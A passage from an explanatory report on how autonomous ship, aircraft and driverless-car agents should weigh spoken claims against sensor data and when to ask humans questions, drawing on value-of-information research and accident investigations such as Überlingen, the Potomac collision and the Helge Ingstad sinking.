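5. It notices a problem partway through a task and asks about it then, for instance when the airline's website is down.

Tier 5 comes closest to the ship's problem, because it includes cases where an unexpected state of the world makes part of an instruction invalid. But the tiers grade how capable the agent is, not how serious its situation is. An agent that always stopped to ask could reach tier 5 and still be waiting for a reply when the ships collided. D'Oro and colleagues left time pressure out on purpose, writing that the framework doesn't focus on speed and responsiveness and that designers should consider these alongside it. The framework's separate tiers for task complexity use time only to measure how long a task would take a competent person, excluding waiting time.

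*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes software that grades conflicts when people update long lists of statements, such as the design of a video game or what an AI assistant remembers about its user. When someone adds a statement, a language model compares it with related ones already on the list and labels each pair "yes" (they conflict), "no" or "ambiguous". "Ambiguous" means that the new statement might indirectly contradict the old one, but it's hard to tell. An early version only marked whether statements conflicted, but pilot users wanted to see degrees of conflict to help them decide where to focus their attention.

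"Ambiguous" is close to the explainable mismatch above. The instructions to the model mention no deadline, probably because a design document doesn't change until someone edits it, though Vaithilingam and colleagues don't give a reason. They leave open which conflicts a system must resolve and which ambiguities it can work through. Citing earlier work, they suggest that agents consult users only on high-impact decisions, which takes harm into account but not time.

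### When a question is worth asking

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a formula for the net value of a question:

net value = V(after the answer) − V(now) − cost of asking.

V is the expected value of the best action available, and V(after the answer) is that value averaged over the possible answers. If the same action is best whatever the answer, the question has no value, however much uncertainty the answer removes.

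Suppose that at minute 2 the agent asks, "Will you still pass astern of me?" and the officer replies within seconds. As in the earlier example, 90% of officers who will turn say yes, and so do 40% of those who will not. If she says yes, p falls from 0.36 to 0.20 and the agent holds its course, as it would have done without asking. If she says no, p rises to 0.77, just above the threshold of 0.71, so the agent turns at once instead of 2 minutes later. Asking saves only about 0.11 units on average. If the call does more harm than that, because the channel is busy or the officer needs her attention elsewhere, the agent should just watch the radar.

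A question is more useful when it is harder to answer by reflex. Suppose the agent asks, "What course are you coming to, and when?" and gets a definite answer from 95% of the officers who will turn but only 10% of those who will not. This question is worth about 0.49 units, more than four times as much as the earlier question.

At minute 4, the yes-or-no question has no value. A yes would lower p from 0.73 to 0.55 and a no would raise it to 0.94, but the agent should turn either way. The answer to the better question could still change the decision, but only if it came almost immediately. Holding course for 2 minutes to hear it would be about 6 units worse than turning now, so the agent should start turning and talk during the turn.

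Some experimental evidence supports this approach over a fixed threshold. Dong and colleagues had language models play two versions of a guessing game, one worth 1 point for identifying an animal and the other worth 10 for diagnosing a patient. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the models scored 14.14 points using the formula, against 11.49 using the best fixed confidence threshold. Across all tasks and penalties, the formula matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But none of these tasks became more dangerous while the model waited for an answer.

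In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how an answer loses value the later an agent receives it. They gave AI agents 84 versions of office, software and tool-use tasks, each missing one piece of information, and supplied that information at set points during the task. In one set of tasks where the goal was unclear, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. The chance fell to 50% for agents that learned it 30% of the way through, and to 39% for those that learned it 70% of the way through, no better than the 40% for agents that never learned it.

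Late information can do harm. Agents that were never told which data to use succeeded 33% of the time, while those told 90% of the way through the task succeeded only 25% of the time. Gulati and colleagues claim that any kind of clarification does more harm than good after the midpoint, but their results on code repair contradict this. Agents that learned a missing rule 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned it. Some of the groups were also very small, with as few as five cases.

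When the agents were free to ask, they often asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced both and may behave differently. A software agent can usually pause while it waits for an answer, but a ship keeps moving, so the ship's problem is harder in this respect.

The person asked may also be busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one human, who is free in each period with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.5 per minute, a question has a one-in-four chance of still being unanswered after 2 minutes. The agent therefore needs to decide in advance what it will do if it gets no answer. LookOut apologises and disappears, which suits an email program. The ship's agent can't treat silence as a reason to do nothing once p has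 passed the threshold.

Wang and colleagues let an agent keep working while it waits for an answer, and the ship should likewise keep tracking the other vessel. But their model assigns the same penalty to every period of delay, whereas in the ship example the risk added by a 2-minute wait rises from 2 units at minute 2 to 10 at minute 4.

They also assume that the human's answers are correct. This assumption is the most likely to fail on the ship. Suppose the officer has ordered a turn and the helmsman misheard her. If the agent asks whether she is turning, she will sincerely say yes, just as she would if the ship were turning, so the agent learns nothing from her answer. The agent would do better to ask her to read her heading from the compass, or to ask a shore station that has its own radar.

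Sometimes it is better to act and let the other person object. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and being corrected afterwards. In a simulated household test where users couldn't correct it, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering test where users could correct it with little effort, it often calculated that asking first would add nothing.

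For the ship, this favours turning early, while there is plenty of sea room. If the officer calls to say she was about to turn, the agent can go back to its old course and has lost only a few minutes.

### The cost of false alarms

With the reliability and radar figures used before, 85 of every 100 promises are honest. An agent that turned away whenever it saw no turn by minute 2 would do so about 40 times, and about 26 of those would be false alarms. If it waited for a second check at minute 4, it would have only about 5 false alarms, but it would miss about one more ship that was going to hold its course.

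The pilot users of Semantic Commit considered missed conflicts catastrophic but didn't mind false alarms, which they could dismiss with a quick skim. Vaithilingam and colleagues therefore made the detector flag conflicts more readily. Compared with a method that gave the model the whole list at once, it found 1.6 times the share of true conflicts, but the share of its warnings that were correct was lower by a factor of 1.6.

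This is reasonable for a document but not for a ship that responds to every warning by turning. The agent can get most of the benefit by using different thresholds for different responses. Looking at the radar again takes almost no time or effort, so a weak mismatch is enough to justify it. A query needs more evidence, and a turn needs more still, unless time is running out.

The absence of an alarm can also mislead people. In a study with 12 participants, five didn't review parts of the list that Semantic Commit had left unmarked. A human supervisor could likewise take an agent's silence to mean that it has checked everything and found no conflict.

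Questions can also do harm when many agents ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed replies added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that cars stopped mid-ride across the city.

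Waymo gives no figures for the backlog, but a calculation shows how suddenly one can build up. Suppose staff can answer 50 requests a minute and normally get 20. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 6 minutes to answer, even though each request was sensible.

Cars that decide separately whether to ask can't take this into account. Wang and colleagues prove that, in their model, no policy that ranks each agent's request by that agent's situation alone is optimal. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy, noted a physical version of the problem in San Francisco, where some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first.

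The power cut may also have made it harder for the cars to ask for help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo blames the backlog of requests and doesn't mention the networks. If both played a part, the outage delayed the answers as well as prompting the cars' questions.

Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of questions the cars ask, but it also gives them another claim to check, since a report can be out of date by the time a car reaches the junction.

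### When the safe option is dangerous

Stopping when in doubt wasn't always safe in San Francisco, though designers often treat it as the safe response. AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve. Axios warns that in an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency crews.

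The threshold formula can include this risk. So far, turning away has cost 5 units whatever the other ship does. Suppose it costs an extra d if the officer was going to keep her promise, because the agent's manoeuvre then gets in her way. The expected cost of acting becomes 5 + (1 − p)d, and the agent should act when

p > (5 + d) / (5 + d + 1000q).

At minute 4, with d at 10, the threshold is 0.60 and the agent still acts. With d at 30, the threshold is 0.78, so holding course is better even though the other ship will probably not turn. The agent should then look for a manoeuvre with a smaller d.

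The choice of manoeuvre matters a great deal in this crossing. At minute 4, the agent is about 1.3 miles short of the collision point. If it brakes and stops after half a mile, it will be almost exactly on the path of a ship that has just turned 30 degrees to pass astern of it.

If the agent instead turns 90 degrees to starboard, it will head in the other ship's original direction. If the other ship keeps going straight, the two will run parallel about a mile apart. If the other ship turns as promised, it will cross well astern of the agent. The turn therefore works in both cases, like the plans that Damm and colleagues' method looks for. But it needs clear water to starboard, which the agent may not have in a narrow channel or heavy traffic.

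Whether a half measure is a good compromise depends on the task. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the software is unsure, and LookOut shows the whole week if it can't work out which day a message means. But a ship that turns only 5 degrees because its controller is unsure gains little room, and the officer on the other ship may not notice the turn.

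## Accident reports: speech believed against the sensors

Recordings often let accident investigators establish to the second what people heard, what their instruments showed and which they followed. But investigators mostly study encounters that ended badly, so their reports can't show how often trusting speech goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 crews hear something that contradicts their instruments, all of them act on what they hear, and it is correct in 900 cases. Any accidents will come from the other 100, so every accident report will describe a crew misled by speech, even though speech was usually right.

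### Überlingen: one order to descend, one advisory to climb

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner heading west and a Boeing cargo aircraft heading north were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling both. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau.

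| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins an order to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Crew starts down; TCAS advisory to climb | TCAS advisory to descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order and the crew acknowledges it | Crew is descending |
| 22 | | TCAS advisory to descend faster |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent to the controller |
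| 8 | TCAS advisory to climb faster | |

The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the Boeing on their TCAS display for about a minute and a half before the controller called. While the controller was still speaking, the instructor in the right-hand seat, whom the BFU regards as the pilot in command, told the pilot flying to descend. The nose started down in the same second that TCAS advised the crew to climb.

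A third pilot, who had no duties on this flight, pointed out the advisory. The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The pilot flying pulled back on the controls for a moment, and the descent stopped getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated his order, the instructor acknowledged it immediately, and the pilot flying pushed the nose down again. When TCAS issued the advisory to climb faster, the third pilot spoke up again, but the aircraft was still descending when it hit the Boeing at 34,890 feet.

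The crew noticed the contradiction, and one of them raised it twice. The controller's repetition of the order seems to have persuaded them, although it was weak evidence that the order was right. According to the BFU's timeline, nobody had told him about the TCAS advisory, so he hadn't weighed the order against it before repeating it.

The controller had noticed the danger late, and the BFU found that his order could no longer ensure the required separation. But it might still have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of impact, so it would have passed more than 1,000 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft would also have moved apart if both crews had followed their TCAS advisories. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

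His order relied on the Boeing staying level, but it began to descend about 9 seconds after he started speaking. When he repeated the order, he told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was at 36,000 feet. The Boeing was still close to that height but was already descending.

The controller also told the crew that the Boeing was at their 2 o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was on their left. The instructor asked where it was, and the third pilot answered, "Here on the left side!" The crew could check the position he gave against their display, and it didn't match. This gave them reason to doubt his order too, since a controller who has misplaced the traffic may be wrong about how to avoid it. But the crew might also have wondered whether there was a second aircraft on the right that TCAS wasn't showing, and they had less than half a minute to work this out.

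The BFU names the controller's late response and the crew's continued descent as the immediate causes. It also found that the rules and manuals on TCAS, from international regulations to the operators' own procedures, were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. In a passage of its analysis quoted on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, the BFU argues that a crew must obey a TCAS advisory at once, because checking with the controller could use up the time left.

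### Washington: the wrong aircraft in sight

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report a year later.

According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the controller told the helicopter crew 2 minutes before the collision that the jet was south of a bridge at 1,200 feet and circling to runway 33. The helicopter's instructor pilot replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of another aircraft by watching it. The controller agreed. But the jet was still 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching from the south in the dark.

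The helicopter had poor radio reception, and its cockpit recorder captured the controller's message without the word "circling". Although the recorder captured the runway number, the NTSB concludes that the crew didn't receive the information that the jet was circling to a different runway, and that this reinforced their mistaken belief that it would not be in their way. According to the NTSB, the instructor reported the traffic in sight without positively identifying it. In a presentation before the final report came out, investigators concluded that the helicopter pilots were looking at a different aircraft, the Oregon television station KTVZ reported.

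With 26 seconds left, a conflict alert went off on the controller's radar display. Six seconds later, with the alarm audible in the background, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment, which blocked most of the instruction. With 15 seconds left and the aircraft 0.84 nautical miles apart, the instructor again said he had an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller approved it.

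The controller responded to the alert with a question, but it couldn't reveal the mistake, because a crew watching the wrong jet would also say yes. Asking the crew where they saw the jet would have been more informative, but 20 seconds was hardly enough time for an answer. The NTSB faults the lack of safety alerts to both crews, since such alerts could have led them to take avoiding action.

The instruction to pass behind the jet had a similar weakness. Even if the crew had received the whole message, it would have helped only if they looked for the right jet. An order to turn to a compass heading wouldn't have depended on what they could see.

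The helicopter crew also misread the controller's question about the jet as a hint about their own position. Six seconds before the collision, the instructor told the pilot to move left, adding that he thought the controller was asking because the helicopter was out towards the middle of the river. A question can therefore fail as a warning even when the listener hears it clearly.

Only the controller had to choose between the helicopter crew's word and a sensor warning. The helicopter had no built-in traffic alerting system. Its crew carried tablets that could have produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots didn't usually watch them when flying low on these routes, and their helmets couldn't relay the alert's sound. The jet's collision avoidance system (TCAS) announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, but by design it doesn't issue climb or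 descend advisories that close to the ground. The jet's crew were on a different radio frequency and never heard the helicopter crew's claim, so they couldn't dispute it.

The NTSB lists many causes. The Federal Aviation Administration had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and had not acted on warnings about collisions. Air traffic control relied too heavily on visual separation, and one controller with a high workload was handling both helicopters and airliners. The NTSB recommends changing the conflict alert to better reflect how serious a conflict is. It also simulated the accident with ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, modified to issue advisories at lower altitudes. In the simulation, the modified system cut the risk of collision by more than 90%, without anyone having to identify an aircraft over the radio.

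### The Hjeltefjord: a tanker mistaken for a platform

Early on 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with the oil tanker Sola TS in the Hjeltefjord, north of Bergen. Seven of the frigate's crew had minor injuries, and the frigate later sank. The officer in charge of the frigate's bridge had made an honest mistake about some lights ahead and repeated it over the radio.

According to the *Part One Report on the Collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) by Norway's accident investigation board (AIBN), the mistake began during a change of watch between 03:45 and 03:53. The outgoing and incoming officers discussed a brightly lit object near an oil terminal on the starboard side and wondered whether it was a quay, a fish farm or a platform. It was the tanker, leaving the terminal with its deck lights on, which made its navigation lights hard to see. The outgoing officer had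 selected an AIS symbol on the display and read the name Sola TS, but the signal had no speed arrow, and both officers assumed the object was stationary.

At 03:45 the tanker was nearly stationary, but it was making 3.2 knots by 03:52 and 6.1 knots by 03:57. The officers believed the object was fixed, so they hadn't set the radar to track it. The frigate's navigation system gave collision alarms only for tracked objects, so their mistake also prevented an alarm that might have corrected it. The helmsman had realised that the lights belonged to a ship, but assumed that the officers knew.

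On the tanker, the pilot saw a ship crossing ahead of him but didn't know its name, because the frigate was receiving AIS signals but not transmitting them. At 03:58:03 he asked the local traffic centre. The operator replied that nobody had reported the vessel, although the frigate's officer had phoned 80 minutes earlier and the centre had logged the call. The operator then remembered the call and gave the pilot the name at 03:59:47. By then, more than half the time between the pilot's first call and the collision had passed.

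With 67 seconds left, the pilot told the frigate to turn to starboard immediately. The officer refused because that would take the frigate too close to the lit object. Twenty seconds later, with the ships 500 metres apart, the officer promised to turn a few degrees to starboard after passing the platform. The "platform" was the tanker, so a turn after passing it would come too late. The officer thought the call came from one of three northbound ships on the other side and that its crew wanted more room.

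The frigate's officer misinterpreted the lights, although the pilot's radio warning was correct. An agent that always preferred its own observations to the radio would have made the same mistake. Radar could have confirmed the warning, but according to AIBN, the bridge team made little use of radar or AIS because it was so sure the object was stationary.

The best clue was the ship's name, "Sola TS", which the pilot had used in his first call to the frigate and the outgoing officer had read on the display a few minutes before. If someone had connected the two, the bridge team would have known that the call was coming from the lit object. The pilot could also have helped by describing his ship as the one with bright lights on the frigate's starboard bow.

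Most of the tanker's avoiding action came late. The pilot ordered a 10-degree turn to starboard with nearly 2 minutes left, but the master didn't call for the engines to stop until 45 seconds before the collision. In the meantime, they tried to warn the frigate by signal lamp and radio. Both men also briefly thought the frigate was turning to starboard, and the traffic centre's radar appeared for a few seconds to show the ships passing clear. An agent that stopped taking avoiding action at the first sign of a turn would have made things worse.

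### Austin: a wrong answer to a useful question

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped on the opposite side of the road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan replied "No". The car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, but nobody was hurt.

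The worker was answering a system prompt and may have pressed a button rather than spoken, but either way the answer was a claim about the situation at that moment. The NTSB's account is preliminary, so it doesn't explain why the worker answered no, and it doesn't give the car's own estimate of whether the signals were active. The agency had not determined a probable cause when it released the account on 3 March 2026.

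The car was right to stop and ask, and its question was specific enough to be useful. Time pressure can't explain the outcome either, because waiting behind a white line or in a lane for a school bus does little harm. For the same reason, this is the easiest of these cases in which to require more than one person's word.

Suppose the car had estimated from its camera images a 0.90 probability that the signals were active, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. (Both figures are invented.) The odds that the signals are active start at 9 to 1. A worker's "No" multiplies them by 0.05/0.95, giving about 0.47 to 1, or a probability of 0.32. If the car drives on, it takes nearly a one-in-three chance of passing an active school bus to avoid a short wait. It could instead ask a second worker, or stay stopped until its cameras show the stop arms folding away.

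Other traffic may also have been misleading. Three cars passed the bus after the Waymo stopped, and another passed before the worker replied. An agent that treats other drivers' behaviour as a sign that it is safe to go could mistake several drivers breaking the same law for independent confirmation. The NTSB doesn't say whether the software or the worker took the passing cars into account.

The Austin school district had reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year. In December 2025, a month before this incident, Waymo had notified the federal road safety regulator of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. Better recognition of school buses would not have been enough if a single wrong answer could still override the car's sensor data.

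### Broken agreements between ships

The clearest case of a broken promise comes from CHIRP. A loaded ship sailing from Australia to China was passing the Lombok Strait in Indonesia when another ship approached from nearly straight ahead, slightly to starboard. The other ship's officer called by radio, and the two agreed to pass starboard to starboard. To make more room, each ship would have to turn to port. The other officer said he was already turning to port, but the first ship's officer could see the other ship turning to starboard and told him so.

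The officers exchanged 11 transmissions, in which the other officer repeatedly confirmed the agreement while his ship continued to do the opposite. The first ship's managers described the other ship's manoeuvres as erratic and confusing, and classed the encounter as a near miss. They blamed the use of radio for collision avoidance and their own officer's failure to call the master.

The officer on the first ship didn't believe the words over what he could see, but he had no better plan than to repeat them. He had already turned to port under an agreement the other ship wasn't keeping, and each new transmission used up time. The account comes only from his side, so it's unclear whether the other officer confused port with starboard, misunderstood the agreement or gave orders that his helmsman got wrong. Whatever the cause, the first officer could have treated the opposite turn as proof that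 the agreement had failed.

In another report to CHIRP, a ferry's officer asked a bulk carrier to pass "green to green", meaning starboard to starboard, and the bulk carrier's officer agreed. About a minute later, the ferry made a large turn to starboard and crossed 1.5 nautical miles ahead of the bulk carrier. The bulk carrier's officer had to call twice to get a reply. The ferry's officer said they wanted to pass port to port instead, but didn't explain why. The two officers had understood each other and the agreed pass was feasible, but the ferry's officer changed the plan without announcing it.

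In that case, an agent could have detected the broken promise from a single clear turn the wrong way. A slow start might explain the missing turn in the earlier ship example, but it can't explain a turn in the wrong direction. An agent can therefore establish a conflict sooner from a wrong turn than from a steady bearing.

CHIRP also recalls a collision in a severe storm, where lightning interference removed a key word from a radio message. The officer who received it heard an instruction contrary to what the other ship was doing. Investigators discovered this by comparing the recordings from both bridges with the coastguard's, which neither officer could do at the time. The missing "circling" over Washington did damage in a similar way, because a message can still sound complete with a word missing.

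### Polesie and Verity: warnings that came too late

Radio calls also mattered in the collision between the cargo ships Polesie and Verity in the German Bight on 24 October 2023, though for a different reason. Verity, which should have kept clear of Polesie, sank, and five of its seven crew died. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the bulk carrier Polesie* (2026) concludes that both watchkeepers were willing to pass too close and took avoiding action late.

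The German traffic centre monitoring the two ships radioed Verity about 5 minutes before the collision. The MAIB considers this relatively late and says the centre failed to use standard phrases that might have alerted the watchkeepers to how serious the situation was. The duplex radio channel made things worse because it let ships hear the shore station but not each other, so neither watchkeeper could hear what the other was telling the centre.

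With the ships less than half a mile apart and about a minute left, the centre's supervisor told Polesie to turn to starboard. The MAIB judged that any intervention at that range was counterproductive, but the instruction was forceful enough that Polesie's officer complied. The evidence does not establish that this was, like Überlingen, a case of someone obeying a spoken instruction against the instruments. Verity had no voyage recorder, its watchkeeper died, and the investigators could not fully question the key witnesses on Polesie or at the traffic centre.

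The MAIB also writes that early use of the radio could have removed doubt about what each ship was doing. This can be reconciled with CHIRP's advice, because CHIRP objects mainly to officers using the radio to renegotiate the collision rules. An officer who calls early to ask what another ship intends, but follows the rules anyway, still has a safe plan if the answer is false.

### What the cases have in common

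In both the Überlingen and Washington accidents, a speaker was sincere but mistaken, and the listener gave the speaker's words more weight than an instrument's warning. The Zurich controller didn't know that the Boeing was descending, and the helicopter's instructor was apparently looking at the wrong jet. In each case, the listener had less than 40 seconds to decide which to trust.

The other cases match only in part. The frigate's officer was sincere and mistaken about the lights, but the tanker's pilot never accepted the answer. The officer near Lombok immediately disputed what he heard. In Austin, the car followed what the worker said, but nobody has yet published why the worker was wrong.

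Several of these conversations went wrong because it was unclear which object the speaker meant. The helicopter's instructor had "an aircraft" in sight, and the frigate's officer wanted to pass "the platform". Each phrase was clear to the speaker. If an agent can't match such a phrase to a single track, it has little reason to treat the danger as resolved.

Just hearing a conversation can also reassure people who aren't part of it. The other people on the frigate's bridge heard only part of what the officer said on the radio, and thought the officer was in control. The traffic centre's operator knew from his radar that the ships were on course to collide, but held back because they were talking to each other. Although he couldn't understand the frigate's replies, he didn't call it until 31 seconds before the collision, according to AIBN. An agent monitoring others' radio traffic should take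 contact between two ships as evidence only that they can hear each other, and keep treating them as a collision risk until their tracks start to diverge.

People also had good reasons to trust what they heard. The NTSB found that visual separation had gradually become the main way of keeping helicopters and airliners apart at the Washington airport, which could only have happened if it usually worked. If a controller heard 2,000 reports of traffic in sight each year and one in 10,000 was about the wrong aircraft, he would hear one mistaken report every 5 years on average, and most of those would pass without a collision or any other sign of the error. He would learn from experience that such reports are reliable, and he would have almost no chance to learn what a false one sounds like.

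## Field incidents and simulator trials: wrong sensors, shared errors and deception

At Überlingen, an agent that always trusted its instruments over the controller would have climbed and missed the other aircraft. The same rule would have failed less than six years earlier on a flight out of Lima, when the altimeters were wrong and a controller unknowingly repeated their error.

### Aeroperú 603: a second source that copied the first

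Shortly after midnight on 2 October 1996, an Aeroperú Boeing 757 took off from Lima for Santiago. Within seconds, the copilot said that all the altimeters had stuck. The aircraft hit the sea 29 minutes later, killing all 70 people on board.

Maintenance staff had put tape over the static ports, the small openings used to measure air pressure outside an aircraft, and nobody had removed it. Altimeters calculate height from that pressure, and airspeed indicators also depend on it, so the tape corrupted both readings. The captain missed the tape during his preflight inspection. James Albright, who writes about aviation accidents, notes that the ports were about 15 feet above the ground and that the tape matched the colour of the area around them.

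The crew soon realised that they couldn't trust their altimeters and asked the Lima controller for help. About 4 minutes after takeoff, the copilot asked whether they were at 4,000 feet, and the controller said they were. He kept giving altitudes close to those shown in the cockpit. He gave the last one, 9,700 feet, 39 seconds before the aircraft first hit the water.

The controller's radar could measure the aircraft's position, but the altitude on his screen came from the aircraft's own transponder, which took it from the taped ports. *Aviation Week* reported this a month after the crash, in an article relayed by Peter Ladkin, and Albright reaches the same conclusion. The aviation safety site SKYbrary summarizes the official report in *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, which is consistent with this account. According to the summary, the captain thought the terrain warnings were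 false because they contradicted the altimeter reading, which the controller had corroborated several times.

In the last minute, the controller also asked what altitude the onboard instruments showed, and the copilot answered 9,700. Both men's readings came from the same source, so neither reading could confirm the other.

The controller also supplied a number that the tape couldn't affect. The crew told him their airspeed was 370 knots, and he replied that their speed over the ground was 220 knots, which his radar had measured from the aircraft's movement. At 10,000 feet the air is thinner, so an indicated 370 knots means more than 400 knots through the air. Both figures could have been right only with a headwind of about 200 knots. An agent therefore can't give a speaker a single reliability score, because the same person can pass on an altitude copied from the aircraft's own instruments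 and a speed measured by radar.

Several instruments on board were also working. The table groups the main readings by whether they depended on the taped ports.

| Reading | Did it depend on the taped ports? | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Altimeters | Yes | 9,700 feet shortly before impact |
| Controller's altitude | Yes, through the transponder | 9,700 feet shortly before impact |
| Overspeed warning | Yes | Flying too fast |
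| Terrain warning | No | Too close to the surface |
| Stall warning | No | Close to stalling |
| Controller's ground speed | No | 220 knots |

A single strip of tape could produce all of the first three rows, which look like separate pieces of evidence that the aircraft was high and fast. The crew would have had to work this out in the dark with alarms sounding almost continuously, some of them false. The captain called the stall warning fictitious, while the copilot argued that it was real. According to Albright, the pilots also didn't realise that a terrain warning can sound over water.

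The investigators criticised the captain for not responding to the terrain warnings or reading the radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface. They also criticised the copilot for not being more insistent. Their 34 recommendations included a cockpit caution for unreliable speed and altitude, and exercises in which controllers play the pilot to learn which information could confuse a crew.

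Before counting a second source as confirmation, an agent can ask whether that source would have given a different reading if the first had been wrong. The controller's altitude would not have differed, so his agreement added almost nothing, like the copied display in the earlier calculation.

### Interference that reaches many craft at once

Radio interference can mislead several aircraft on the same day. On 1 March 2025, a month after the collision over the Potomac, several crews near Reagan Washington National Airport received collision alerts from TCAS. The FAA said there was no conflicting traffic, according to AirlineGeeks' *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts*. Flying's *Legislators Question Alleged Counter-Drone System Misuse Near D.C* reports that the alerts also affected Coast Guard aircraft.

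Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*, that the FAA and Senator Ted Cruz blamed the false TCAS alerts on tests of counter-drone equipment. Cruz told a Senate hearing that the Navy had used the same radio band as TCAS, although the FAA had warned against it. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this account. The Secret Service denied involvement, and an investigation was still open when Flying published *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The evidence for the cause is therefore testimony, not a published technical investigation.

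One crew received a false alert at about 1,200 feet and sincerely told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us". An agent nearby might have received its own false alert and then heard this crew apparently confirm it, although both alerts came from the same interference. A fault in a shared radio band can therefore corrupt both an agent's sensor readings and the spoken reports it hears.

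False alarms can also have more ordinary accidental causes. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) notes that the FAA acknowledges false collision advisories in its guidance, including some in which an aircraft briefly tracks itself as a threat. Terrain warnings are also vulnerable because they depend on the radio altimeter. At one airport, emissions from a nearby military radar turned out to be causing a series of terrain warnings on approach.

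The best-known example at sea, described in *Vessels Cybersecurity* (Caprolu, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2020), happened in the Black Sea in June 2017. At least 20 ships reported satellite positions that jumped around or put them on land near an airport. In clear conditions, satellite positions are usually accurate to within 5 metres. The crews fell back on manual navigation and older equipment. This single incident doesn't show how often such interference happens today.

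AIS broadcasts a false position to every ship nearby, and an officer who reads it out by radio will seem to confirm it. Radar can expose some of these errors but not all. In the crossing example, the ships start 3 miles apart. If interference puts both at the same airport, the distance between their broadcast positions is zero while radar still measures 3 miles. But if it moves both positions 1 mile east, the distance between them remains 3 miles, and radar and AIS agree. The agent could still avoid the other ship, but it might run aground, because both ships are a mile from where the chart shows them. To catch the error, it would have to take a radar range to something fixed, such as a headland.

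### How pilots responded to repeated false alarms

An agent could reasonably respond to false alarms by trusting the alarm less. A simulator trial in *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019) shows how far people take this. Thirty pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 flew a desktop simulator. After a practice flight, each pilot flew three times, with a different system giving false information each time. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks on aircraft systems, but not which attacks to expect or when.

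On one flight, the simulator attempted to trigger ten alerts about aircraft that didn't exist. A pilot can set TCAS to full advisories, which include orders to climb or descend; to traffic warnings only; or to standby, which turns its protection off. Of the 30 pilots, 26 reduced the setting, and 11 of these ended on standby. On average, they received 4.5 climb or descend advisories before switching to warnings only, and nearly 3 more warnings before switching to standby.

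Four pilots kept the full setting. Three of them suspected that the alerts were false but thought giving up the protection was too risky. The fourth didn't know that a warnings-only setting existed. Two pilots turned back to the departure airport, and six tried to steer around the nonexistent traffic or climb above it.

The second false signal was a terrain warning close to the runway. Two thirds of the pilots abandoned their first approach, and many of them described this as automatic. On the next approach, most of those who had gone around either switched the warning off or landed despite it. In all, 12 pilots switched it off, and none of them would have trusted it again later in the flight. Including the 11 cases in which pilots put TCAS on standby, pilots turned off the affected alarm system in 23 of 60 cases.

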